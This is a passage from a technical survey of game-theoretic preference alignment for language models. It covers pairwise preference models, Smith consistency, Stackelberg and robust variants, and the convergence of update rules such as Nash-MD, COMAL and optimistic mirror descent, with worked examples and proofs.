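This design has two advantages over a judge that reads both responses together. It processes each response once, so comparing K responses takes K passes through the network instead of about K². And swapping the two responses always turns P into 1 − P, so their order has no effect.

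Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the reward model averaged 74.9% and the best pairwise model averaged 82.3%. With 8 billion parameters, the averages were closer, at 90.6% and 91.9%, and the best pairwise model scored lower than the reward model on safety and reasoning.

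These gains are not evidence of cycles, because each RewardBench item contains one pair, and a reward model can order any single pair correctly. The extra coordinates and prompt-dependent weights may make the pairwise model easier to fit, which would also explain why the advantage shrinks with a stronger base model. The benchmark is also an indirect test of human choice, since many of its verdicts follow from how the pair was built, as when correct code is paired with buggy code.

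Zhang and colleagues tested cycles separately, on datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated on several qualities. They selected comparisons that formed cycles in which, for example, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The pairwise model predicted 100% of the verdicts, and the reward models predicted 50% to 63%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so three of the four reward models were close to the maximum of 67%, although Zhang and colleagues compare them to random guessing. The experiment confirms that the pairwise model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people have them.

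Zhang and colleagues used each kind of model to train Llama 3 8B and measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, the policies trained with the pairwise model had higher raw win rates in all four comparisons, but they also wrote longer responses, and their win rates were lower after the benchmark's correction for length. In one comparison, the raw win rate was 45.6% with the pairwise model and 42.1% with the other, while the corrected rates were 36.1% and 40.0%.

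### What the equilibrium guarantees

If preferences contain a cycle among the best responses, a majority will prefer some other response to any single one that is chosen. In social choice theory, Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 that a group facing this problem choose by lottery, using a lottery that no other lottery beats in expected votes. Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. These maximal lotteries are the equilibria of the unregularised preference game.

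A maximal lottery is guaranteed to win at least half the time, and adding a duplicate of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two thirds of the time, and we add a paraphrase of b that judges consider equal to it. The equilibrium still gives a and c a third each, and b and its paraphrase share the remaining third. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs scores the original three responses equally, but after the addition it ranks a first, because a now has two opponents it usually beats and its average win rate rises to 56%. This matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

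The equilibrium also avoids responses outside the Smith set, which is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. A method is Smith consistent if it never gives a response from outside the set.

The preference game has this property if there are no ties, and the reason is simple. Suppose a policy sometimes gives a response from outside the Smith set. An opponent can copy only the part of the policy inside the set, scaled up to a full distribution. Against this opponent, the inside part wins half the time and the outside part wins less than half. The policy therefore wins less than half overall, so it cannot be an equilibrium. (If the policy lies entirely outside the set, any member of the set beats it.)

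Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which other games share this property. They replace the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be any function. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent exactly when two conditions hold:

- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, so that one player's gain is the other's loss;
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2, so that losing a comparison always pays less than a draw.

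The win rate itself satisfies both conditions. So do the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), which equal the difference in reward when Bradley–Terry holds.

The squared win rate fails the first condition. Suppose there are two groups of three responses, and within each group the responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Every member of the first group beats every member of the second 55% of the time, so the first group is the Smith set. With the squared win rate as payoff, the solution still gives the second group 26% of the probability.

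The theorem also implies that a learned preference model can misjudge the size of every margin without breaking Smith consistency, provided that it distorts the margins consistently, picks the right winner in each pair and treats the two positions symmetrically. Shi and colleagues note that several widely used preference models do not guarantee that symmetry. Picking the right winner is hardest where margins are small.

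### Should a policy match the spread of preferences?

Smith consistency has a drawback when opinion is divided. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the equilibrium always gives the first. Shi and colleagues take an alternative, called preference matching, from a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues. When Bradley–Terry holds, the matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In this example, it would give the first response 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time.

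Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff rule of a natural kind makes this policy the game's only solution for every set of preferences. Under these rules, response i receives f(π*(i)/π*(j)) against a different response j and a constant C against itself, where π* is the target policy and f is any smooth function. Neither f nor C may depend on π* or on the number of responses, n. These rules include every payoff that is a smooth function of the win rate, because under Bradley–Terry the win rate depends only on π*(i)/π*(j).

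The proof begins by showing that if π* is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every response j:

Σ_{i≠j} π*(i) f( π*(i)/π*(j) ) + C π*(j) = constant

This has to hold for every possible target. Moving a little probability between two other responses and comparing the results shows that f can only have the form a log x + b + c/x. Substituting this into the equation leaves two terms that vary with j:

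−a log π*(j) + [ C − b + c(n − 1) ] π*(j)

For their sum to be constant for every target, a and the bracket must both be zero. The bracket can be zero for every n only if c = 0 and C = b. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is a solution and π* is not unique. If C may depend on n, setting c = −1, b = 0 and C = n − 1 avoids this problem, but n is the number of responses a language model could write, which is enormous and unknown.

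The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, and adding it changes the result considerably. For ordinary RLHF, the closed-form optimum is exactly the matching policy if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. The regularised preference game comes close to that policy in simple cases. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a probability p that the first wins, the equilibrium log-odds are (p − 1/2)/τ. With τ = 0.25, a 60–40 split of opinion gives a policy of 59.9% and 40.1%, while a 90–10 split gives 83% and 17%. Researchers often use much smaller penalties. Pásztor and colleagues selected τ = 0.001 for their experiments. With that value and a uniform reference policy, even a 51–49 split would give the first response more than 99.99% of the time.

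Matching is also a questionable goal for many prompts. If 10% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a matching policy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Matching is also sensitive to duplicates. Suppose one good response has a reward of 5 and a thousand poor ones have a reward of 0. The good response beats each poor one more than 99% of the time, but the matching policy gives the good response only 13% of the time.

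The case for matching is strongest on questions of opinion or taste, where the minority is not mistaken. When a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response and none on the one the minority prefers. It mixes responses only when a cycle means that no single response beats all the others, and even then its proportions need not follow the sizes of the groups. Liu and colleagues are right that the equilibrium can avoid collapsing onto one response, but this protects minority views only weakly. Proportional representation has to be a separate objective, and specifying it requires first deciding which responses count as different.

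### Letting one player answer second

Several papers change the rules of the game. In the Stackelberg game of Pásztor and colleagues, the follower sees the leader's answer before giving its own, so the leader doesn't need to randomise. This is useful where people expect consistent answers.

If Condorcet's three groups instead have shares of 40% (*a*, *b*, *c*), 35% (*b*, *c*, *a*) and 25% (*c*, *a*, *b*), the ordinary equilibrium chooses *a* 50% of the time, *b* 20% and *c* 30%. The Stackelberg leader always chooses *a*, because its worst result, a 40% win rate against *c*, is better than the worst result of any alternative. The leader's choice is consistent, but it lacks the ordinary equilibrium's guarantee of winning at least half the time.

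The follower is instead useful when a user can ask for several responses. Suppose the three groups are equal and a user keeps asking until the model gives their favourite response. Independent samples from the ordinary equilibrium include it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The follower moves around the cycle, so it gives that response within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. Much of this advantage comes from having the previous answer as input, and any method that avoided repeats would gain in the same way.

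Pásztor and colleagues trained a single model of 0.5 billion parameters to play both leader and follower, with a different prompt for each. The leader won 50% of comparisons against a model trained by the Nash method of Munos and colleagues. The follower beat the same Nash model 59% of the time and its own leader about 60%. The follower also improved on other models' answers, whereas the Nash model did not improve on its own answers when asked to. These tests used the training preference function as the judge. The follower needs two generations for each final answer.

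A larger run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, revealed another drawback. The follower got worse at obeying explicit instructions, as measured by IFEval, where its score fell from 67% to 62% while the leader's rose to 72%. Both improved on AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower.

### Playing against several opponents

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes training each policy against a population of opponents, because a single opponent may represent too narrow a range of preferences.

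Whether this changes the goal depends on the payoff. If a player receives its average win rate over the opponents, then facing several policies is the same as facing one policy that mixes them, because win rates are linear. When all the players end up with the same policy, that policy satisfies the same equation as the two-player equilibrium. Any benefit must then come from the training path. For instance, including earlier versions of the policy among the opponents could make it less likely to cycle as it adapts to the latest one. Sampling from or evaluating each opponent takes extra computation.

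### Playing safe when the oracle is uncertain

In the robust game of Ahmed and colleagues, the opponent may shift the estimated preference probabilities as long as the KL divergence, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. A radius of 0.2 is large, since it lets the opponent change one pair's preference from 50–50 to 80–20.

Ahmed and colleagues compared robust training with ordinary equilibrium training in 60 small games, each with one very slim margin. When the test allowed the same radius ρ as training, the robust policy had the better worst case in every game, by 0.016 to 0.049 depending on ρ. But a policy trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium when the real errors were limited to 0.05 or 0.10. The right choice of ρ therefore depends on how wrong the estimates are.

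They also trained language models to summarise text, using PairRM as the judge during training and three other language models as judges afterwards. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49% in the sixth. These results are encouraging, but the convergence proof covers only small games with a fixed list of responses. Even for these games, the method solves an approximation, because finding the exact worst case is computationally hard in general.

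Another weakness is that an average win rate can hide bad outcomes. Suppose one response beats each of three equally likely opponents 60% of the time, while another beats two of them 90% of the time and never beats the third. Both win 60% on average. Horwitz and colleagues address this by replacing the average with a risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure averages only the worst cases. Over the worst third, the first response still scores 60% and the second scores zero.

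This change breaks the rule that one player's gain is the other's loss. Horwitz and colleagues show that a single policy can still find the equilibrium by playing against itself, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. Their guarantee of fast convergence requires the KL penalty to be large relative to the distortion from the risk measure. Risk estimates from a few samples are biased, so the method learns the bias during training and corrects for it. In a small simulated game with batches of 15 samples, this correction cut the remaining error about fiftyfold.

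In their language-model experiments, Horwitz and colleagues report better safety win rates with no statistically significant loss in ordinary preference win rates. They motivate the method partly by responses that some people love and others hate. But the version they analyse in most detail averages each comparison over people before measuring risk over the opponent's responses, so a response that divides people evenly is treated as an ordinary draw. Their general formulation can detect the division by applying the risk measure to annotators as well, but this requires data on who preferred what.

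## Update rules and where they converge

Nobody can directly compute the equilibrium of a real preference game, because it depends on the win rates among all the responses a model could give. Training has to approach it through many small updates, each based on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Some update rules converge to the equilibrium, while others circle it indefinitely, even though every new version of the model beats the one before.

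### One model playing itself

The usual way to solve a two-player game is to train two policies against each other. For language models, this means keeping two large networks in memory and dealing with unstable training. Swamy and colleagues prove that a preference game needs only one policy. If both players start with the same policy and follow the same update rule, each faces an opponent identical to itself. The same payoff rule applies to both, so they make the same change each round and remain identical. A single model can therefore train against its own samples.

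The basic rule is the multiplicative-weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) / Z_t

Here η is the step size and Z_t is the normalising constant. Responses that do well against the current policy gain probability, and the others lose it. The new policy exactly maximises η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_t), so each round resembles RLHF with the win rate against the current policy as the reward and the current policy in place of π_ref. The rule is a form of mirror descent.

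This rule's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies it produces. Regret is how much more a player would have won by giving the best fixed response in every round. Let R be the total regret after T rounds. A policy playing itself wins exactly half the time, so no fixed response can have averaged a win rate above 1/2 + R/T. A response's average win rate over the rounds equals its win rate against the average policy, so no opponent beats the average policy more than 1/2 + R/T of the time, and that policy's duality gap is at most 2R/T. SPO (self-play preference optimisation), the method of Swamy and colleagues, can use any update rule whose regret grows more slowly than T.

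*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of 4√(D/T) for multiplicative weights after T rounds, where D is the largest KL divergence any policy can have from the starting policy. With three responses and a uniform starting policy, D is log 3, and the bound falls below 0.1 after about 1,760 rounds. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T, when one response beats all the others by a clear margin and no other match-up is more lopsided.

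Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, also converges on average. In each round, the player switches entirely to the best reply to an even mixture of all the opponent's past policies. Replying to the mixture avoids the endless cycling that comes from replying only to the latest policy.

An average policy is awkward to use with language models because sampling from it means picking one of the T saved models at random for each response, which requires storing and serving all of them. Averaging the networks' parameters leaves only one model to store and serve, but it does not give the same policy. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of past parameters as the opponent in a variant called Nash-EMA, which they describe as only an approximation to the mixture. In practice, people nearly always deploy the last policy or the best checkpoint, and the regret argument does not apply to either.

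Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots against a baseline that refitted a reward model throughout training. SPO scored each trajectory by its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. When the preferences followed a true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the baseline. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse in some environments, probably because fitting a reward model averages out noise.

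In another test, a four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and the preferences between final directions formed a cycle around the compass. By symmetry, the equilibrium favours no direction. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. Its behaviour over the whole run therefore resembled the equilibrium, but the policy at any one moment favoured a particular direction.

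### Beating the last version while moving away

The same thing happens in a game small enough to work by hand. Suppose y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each two thirds of the time. The equilibrium gives each response a third. Start from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 3. Against this policy the win rates are:

- y1: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.483
- y2: 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.550
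- y3: 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.467

Multiplying each probability by exp(3 × win rate) and normalising gives (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). The new policy beats the old one 50.3% of the time, but its distance from the equilibrium, KL(π*‖π), has risen from 0.070 to 0.075.

This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose the equilibrium π* uses every response. Then every response must win exactly half the time against π*: none can win more, and if any won less, π* would win less than half against itself. It follows that P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2 for every policy π_t. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* gives

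KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2

Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from π_t. Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives Z_t ≥ exp(η P(π_t ≻ π_t)) = exp(η/2). So log Z_t ≥ η/2, and the distance never falls. If π_t gives every response some probability, the distance stays the same only when π_t is an equilibrium.

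Each new policy π_{t+1} wins at least half the time against its predecessor π_t. It maximises η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_t), and keeping π_t would score η/2, so its win rate is at least 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η. A researcher who compares each checkpoint with the previous one would see steady progress even while the policy moves away from equilibrium.

The duality gap can also be misleading over a short run. In this example it falls from 0.100 to 0.057 in the first four steps, then climbs to 0.125 by the seventh, when y2 has replaced y1 as the most likely response. The KL distance rises at every step and reaches 0.114. A smaller η slows the drift, which is proportional to η² for small steps, but doesn't reverse it.

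The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. If a single response beats all the others, P(π* ≻ π_t) exceeds one half, and the extra term can move the policy toward the equilibrium. If the equilibrium mixes some responses and excludes others, the probabilities of the excluded responses shrink, and the policy then tends to cycle among the rest.

### Nash-MD and the pull of the reference policy

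Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, makes the last policy converge by solving the regularised game. It first blends the current policy with the reference policy, then updates against that blend:

π_t^mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t^mix) )

The blend is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities. This example uses the even cycle again, with the same start, η = 3, τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. By symmetry, the regularised equilibrium also gives each response a probability of one third. One Nash-MD step moves the policy to (0.431, 0.349, 0.221) and reduces its distance from equilibrium from 0.070 to 0.037.

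Munos and colleagues prove that at every step

KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ‖π_t) + 2η²

where π*_τ is the regularised equilibrium. The factor 1 − ητ comes from the pull towards π_ref, and the 2η² allows for the outward drift. As η shrinks, the drift shrinks faster than the pull. A constant step size only guarantees getting within about 2η/τ of the equilibrium, but steps of η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)) remove that floor and give

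KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T+1) )

The bound follows by induction. If it holds at step t, the inequality implies that the next distance is at most (8/τ²)[ t/((t+1)(t+2)) + 1/(t+2)² ], which is less than 8/(τ²(t+2)).

The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is an advantage for language models. But because of the factor 1/τ², guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps with τ = 0.1 and 800 million with τ = 0.001, the value Pásztor and colleagues used. These are worst-case figures, and the bound can be very loose. In the example above, the 2η² term alone is 18.

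Ordinary online mirror descent on the regularised game starts from the same geometric mixture as Nash-MD and differs only in computing win rates against π_t instead of the mixture. In the even cycle, it reduces the distance to 0.041, nearly as far as Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues attributed their method's clean last-iterate bound to using the mixture as the opponent, since the existing last-iterate result for mirror descent gave slower convergence as the smallest probability in π_ref shrank.

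Later work has weakened that case. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary mirror descent multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ητ/2 at every step, provided that η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5). With τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, cutting the distance a hundredfold takes about 470 steps. This rate, called linear convergence, is much faster than the 1/T bound for Nash-MD. The penalty makes the last policy converge, so the special opponent is optional. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support this. With larger penalties, mirror descent nearly matched their own faster method, while Nash-MD with a fixed step size stalled at a higher duality gap.

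With a strong enough penalty, the updates can still converge when the step size is infinite, meaning that each round jumps straight to the regularised best reply to the current policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves geometric convergence in this case when the payoffs are small enough in a norm that it defines. In the even cycle with an even reference policy, each jump multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about 0.096/τ, so the deviation shrinks if τ is above 0.096 and grows if it is below.

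### Removing the bias by moving the reference

All these last-iterate results lead to the regularised equilibrium, which some policies can beat in the original game. COMAL, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, removes this bias with an outer loop. It solves the regularised game with the current policy as the reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Each round's solution satisfies

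π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ ) / Z

This is the multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/τ, except that the opponent is the new policy, not the old one. That reverses the drift. Averaging the logarithm of this equation over π_{t+1} gives log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t). Averaging it over π*, which wins at least half the time against anything, then gives

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

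The distance falls whenever the policy moves, for any τ. From the same start in the even cycle, with 1/τ = 3, a COMAL round ends at (0.465, 0.346, 0.189). This is very close to where multiplicative weights ended, but COMAL reduces the distance to 0.065, while multiplicative weights increased it to 0.075.

The new policy isn't known in advance, so each COMAL round must solve for it in many smaller steps. Liu and colleagues prove that approximate solutions suffice if each round makes enough progress. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), which another group proposed at about the same time, belongs to the same family, but Liu and colleagues say its theory requires an exact solution each round.

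Liu and colleagues compared several methods on a game with three responses. In this game yb beats ya 90% of the time, yc beats yb 90% of the time, and ya beats yc 80% of the time. The only equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and every method started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *COMAL*, explain the results:

- Iterative DPO jumped between policies that gave almost always the same response. Each round settled on one response, the next batch of comparisons showed that another beat it, and the policy switched.
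- Iterative IPO, which repeatedly applies the loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is equivalent to mirror descent when samples are plentiful. It cycled away from the equilibrium, as did SPPO, a close approximation to the same update.
- INPO, which performs mirror descent on the regularised game, settled at a point with a constant gap in the original game.
- COMAL converged to the equilibrium.

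The result confirms the theory, but the game was chosen to bring out cycling. It consists only of one lopsided cycle, and each method had enough samples that noise mattered little. If the game had a response that beat all the others, the cycling explanation for iterative DPO would not apply.

### Looking ahead by one step

Some methods get most of COMAL's benefit without solving a full game each round. Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then returns to the starting point to make the real update with those win rates. Without a penalty, one such step in the even cycle gives (0.462, 0.349, 0.189), almost the same as COMAL's answer. Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 mirror-prox method in optimisation uses the same two-stage step. Nash Mirror Prox applies this step to preference games, and *Proximal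 Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also draws on this tradition.

In the regularised game, each EGPO step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 1 − ητ. If the win rates are noisy estimates with independent errors, the distance shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a floor proportional to the noise variance. With τ proportional to ε, EGPO reaches a duality gap of ε in the original game in Õ(1/ε) steps, where Õ omits logarithmic factors.

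The theorem behind this rate restricts η to at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses, so the number of steps grows with n/ε. Mirror descent on a lightly regularised game needs Õ(1/ε²) steps by the analysis of Liu and colleagues, with no such restriction. Up to logarithmic factors, EGPO has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 1/n, which is extremely small for a language model because n is extremely large.

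Optimistic mirror descent avoids the trial step by using the last round's win rates as a guess for the next round's. It updates the policy on that guess, then corrects the update once the real win rates are known. The guess is good in self-play because the opponent changes only as fast as the policy does. Zhang and colleagues use this to improve the bound on the average policy's duality gap from 4√(D/T) to 4√D/T. With three responses, the new bound reaches 0.1 after 42 rounds, compared with about 1,760 before. Their implementation returns the last policy, about which they prove nothing.

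In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) can also converge, at a linear rate and without a penalty.

| Method | Game it solves | Policy that converges | Guarantee | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (SPO) | Original | Average | Gap of order 1/√T | One policy fit |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Original | Average | Gap of order 1/T | Two policy fits |
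| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL distance at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) | One policy fit |
| Mirror descent with penalty | Regularised | Last | Linear, factor 1 − ητ/2 | One policy fit |
| MPO | Regularised, then original | Last | Linear, then disputed | One regularised game |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Converges, no rate for the outer loop | One regularised game |
| EGPO | Regularised, or original with small τ | Last | Linear, or Õ(1/ε) steps | Two gradient steps |
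| OMWU | Original, with full support | Last | Linear after a burn-in | Two gradient steps |

Sources disagree on the entry for MPO. Zhou and colleagues list it as eventually reaching the original equilibrium, with no rate, while Chen and colleagues say it takes Õ(1/ε²) steps.

A "policy fit" means training the network over many gradient steps until it matches the target policy that the formula defines. The last column matters because real runs cut this inner training short. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the methods that needed a policy fit (SPPO, MPO and optimistic mirror descent) failed to converge with ten inner steps per round, despite an extensive search over settings, and still took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. But whether a method needs a policy fit depends partly on the implementation, since Zhou and colleagues show that mirror descent and Nash-MD can also run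 with one gradient step per update.

### The full-support condition

The OMWU theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. COMAL's convergence theorem makes essentially the same assumption, requiring an equilibrium that gives a positive probability to every response the initial model can produce.

This assumption is demanding for language models because, as the proof above showed, every response must then win exactly half the time against the equilibrium. A language model gives some tiny probability to any string, so even a page of gibberish would have to win half the time against the best available policy. The condition also fails whenever one response beats all the others, which is the easiest kind of game. Restricting the game to responses that belong in an equilibrium would solve the problem, but it would require knowing them in advance. Without the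 condition, COMAL still has a weaker guarantee that its distance to any equilibrium within the initial model's support never increases.

Even when the condition holds, OMWU's speed depends on the game. Let p be the smallest probability in the equilibrium it approaches. The linear phase has a rate proportional to p³ and begins only after a burn-in whose bound contains the factor n²/p⁶. Since p is at most 1/n, that factor is at least 100 million for a game with ten responses. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are far from tight, and their result still improves on a 2020 analysis that required a unique equilibrium and had corresponding terms exponential in log(n)/p. But tighter bounds can't entirely remove the dependence on the game, because they cite a 2024 proof that the last policy of OMWU and many related methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two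 actions.

In simulations with ten responses, OMWU converged linearly every time, while the methods with a penalty of 0.001 stopped at a gap whose size depended on the penalty. OMWU was not tested on a language model because of limited resources.

### When the preferences have to be learned

The results so far assume that the win rates are known. In practice, the learner has to query an oracle about particular pairs of responses, so it gets preference data only on the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* studies this problem and measures regret as the sum of the duality gaps over the rounds of training.

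Its negative result concerns INPO, which samples only from its current policy. There is a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, for as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp( 1/(4τ) )

where n is now the number of samples per round. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that covers the first 1.8 billion samples. With τ = 0.1 the exponential is only about 12, and the result has no force.

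A response can be extremely rare under the reference policy π_ref and still matter greatly at equilibrium when τ is small, because the penalty lets odds change by a factor of up to exp(1/τ). A policy that learns only from its own samples will not find such a response. Fresh sampling keeps the data close to what the model currently writes, but it doesn't make the model explore other responses.

The proposed remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to choose informative responses. In each round:

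1. It pairs responses from an earlier version of the policy with responses from the explorer, and estimates how often each would beat the current policy.
2. It fits the new policy to the mirror-descent target, with an extra term that rewards likelihood on the policy's own recent samples. This term holds the new policy close to the old one.
3. It picks a new explorer whose responses reveal the largest disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to how tightly the existing data limit that disagreement.

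ENPO's regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, without the impractical exponential dependence on 1/τ. However, the number of queries needed in round t grows like t³, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Halving the average gap requires four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many queries. The paper does not try to optimise the number of queries, which remains impractical as the theorem stands.

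A variant called BENPO achieves regret of order log(T)/τ, but it has to learn an explicit preference model and solve the resulting game exactly in every round, using a subroutine called a minimax oracle. Earlier work proved a √T bound with minimax oracles in 2024, followed by logarithmic bounds that either depended exponentially on 1/τ or applied only to linear models. It is still unknown whether simple iterative updates can achieve logarithmic regret without a minimax oracle.

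### Tabular policies and neural networks

Most of these guarantees, including the rates for Nash-MD, COMAL, EGPO, OMWU and both forms of mirror descent, hold only for tabular policies, which store a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. A table can raise the probability of one response without changing the relative odds of the others. A neural network shares its parameters across all responses and prompts, so changing one probability changes many others, and the network may be unable to represent the policy that the update rule produces.

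Two results are somewhat more general. SPO's regret argument works for any convex set of policies, given an update rule with low regret over that set. Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, because a single network of that size usually can't represent a mixture of two others. ENPO's analysis works for any finite class of policies that contains the result of nearly every mirror-descent update made from within it, but this condition is hard to check for a real model.

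Some theorems also allow for errors. COMAL's covers inexact solutions and EGPO's covers independent noise, but neither covers a network that consistently misses the target in the same direction. Chen and colleagues' simulations offer limited reassurance. OMWU still did better than the alternatives when small neural policies chose among 100 responses, although its theorem no longer applied.

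## Training losses that approximate the updates

An update rule gives a formula for the next policy. For multiplicative weights it is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) / Z_t

In a small game, one can apply the update formula to each response in turn, but a language model has far too many possible responses. The normalising constant Z_t is a sum over all of them, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Practical methods train the network with a loss or gradient that needs only a few sampled responses per prompt. Policy-gradient methods never compute the formula, so they don't need Z_t. Pairwise losses compare two responses to the same prompt, which makes Z_t cancel. SPPO replaces Z_t with a constant.

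### Policy gradients

Munos and colleagues adapt Nash-MD to neural networks in a method called Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. At each step it treats the opponent π' as fixed and moves the policy uphill on the payoff of the regularised game. The gradient of an average over the policy's responses is itself an average over those responses:

∇ Σ_y π(y) f(y) = Σ_y π(y) f(y) ∇ log π(y)

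Sampling can therefore estimate it. Nash-MD-PG draws y from the current policy and y' from the opponent, and moves the network's parameters in the direction

[ P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] ∇ log π(y)

Apart from the penalty, a response that beats its opponent becomes more likely and one that loses becomes less likely. The last term in the bracket lowers the probability of responses that the policy generates more often than π_ref does.

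The 1/2 is a baseline that reduces noise in the gradient. Subtracting a constant from f doesn't change the average gradient, because Σ_y π(y) ∇ log π(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. If the oracle returns plain wins and losses in equal numbers, subtracting 1/2 from P(y ≻ y') changes its values from 1 and 0 to ±1/2, which lowers the mean square from 1/2 to 1/4. PPO trains a critic to supply a baseline, but in the preference game 1/2 is a natural choice because every policy wins half the time against itself.

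P(y ≻ y') can come from a learned preference model or from one person's verdict, entered as 1 or 0. A single verdict is noisy but right on average, and it avoids the errors of a learned model. However, it requires people to be available while training runs.

The mixture opponent is harder to reproduce. Tabular Nash-MD plays against a geometric mixture of the current policy and π_ref, and that mixture has its own normalising constant over whole responses. Munos and colleagues mix the policies one token at a time instead. At each position they average the two networks' log-probabilities for the next token, with weight α on π_ref and 1 − α on the current policy, rescale over the vocabulary and sample. (Their paper writes β for α.)

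Mixing the two policies token by token gives a different distribution from mixing them over whole responses. Suppose α = 1/2 and both policies begin a response with A or B equally often. After B, they agree on what follows. After A, the current policy writes x 90% of the time and z 10%, while π_ref does the reverse. The token-by-token mixture begins with A half the time. The whole-response mixture begins with A only 37.5% of the time, because a geometric mean is small where the two policies disagree. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

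Nash-MD-PG also takes a single gradient step instead of solving the exact update's full optimisation problem against a frozen opponent. In practice, it sets the mixing weight α separately from τ, whereas the convergence theorem ties α to ητ.

Rosset and colleagues argue that these methods are hard to scale because the policy, the baseline and the win rates used as rewards all change at once. Nash-MD-PG avoids part of the problem by keeping its baseline constant. It still needs new samples from both players at every step, and generating text is slow.

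### Losses on pairs of responses

Taking the logarithm of the update gives

log( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

Since Z_t is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting this equation for y2 from the one for y1 removes it:

log( π_{t+1}(y1)/π_t(y1) ) − log( π_{t+1}(y2)/π_t(y2) ) = η [ P(y1 ≻ π_t) − P(y2 ≻ π_t) ]

DPO removes its own constant in the same way. The network can compute the left side of the equation, and queries to the oracle can be used to estimate the right. A policy that satisfies the equation for every pair must be the exact update, because its probabilities must also sum to one.

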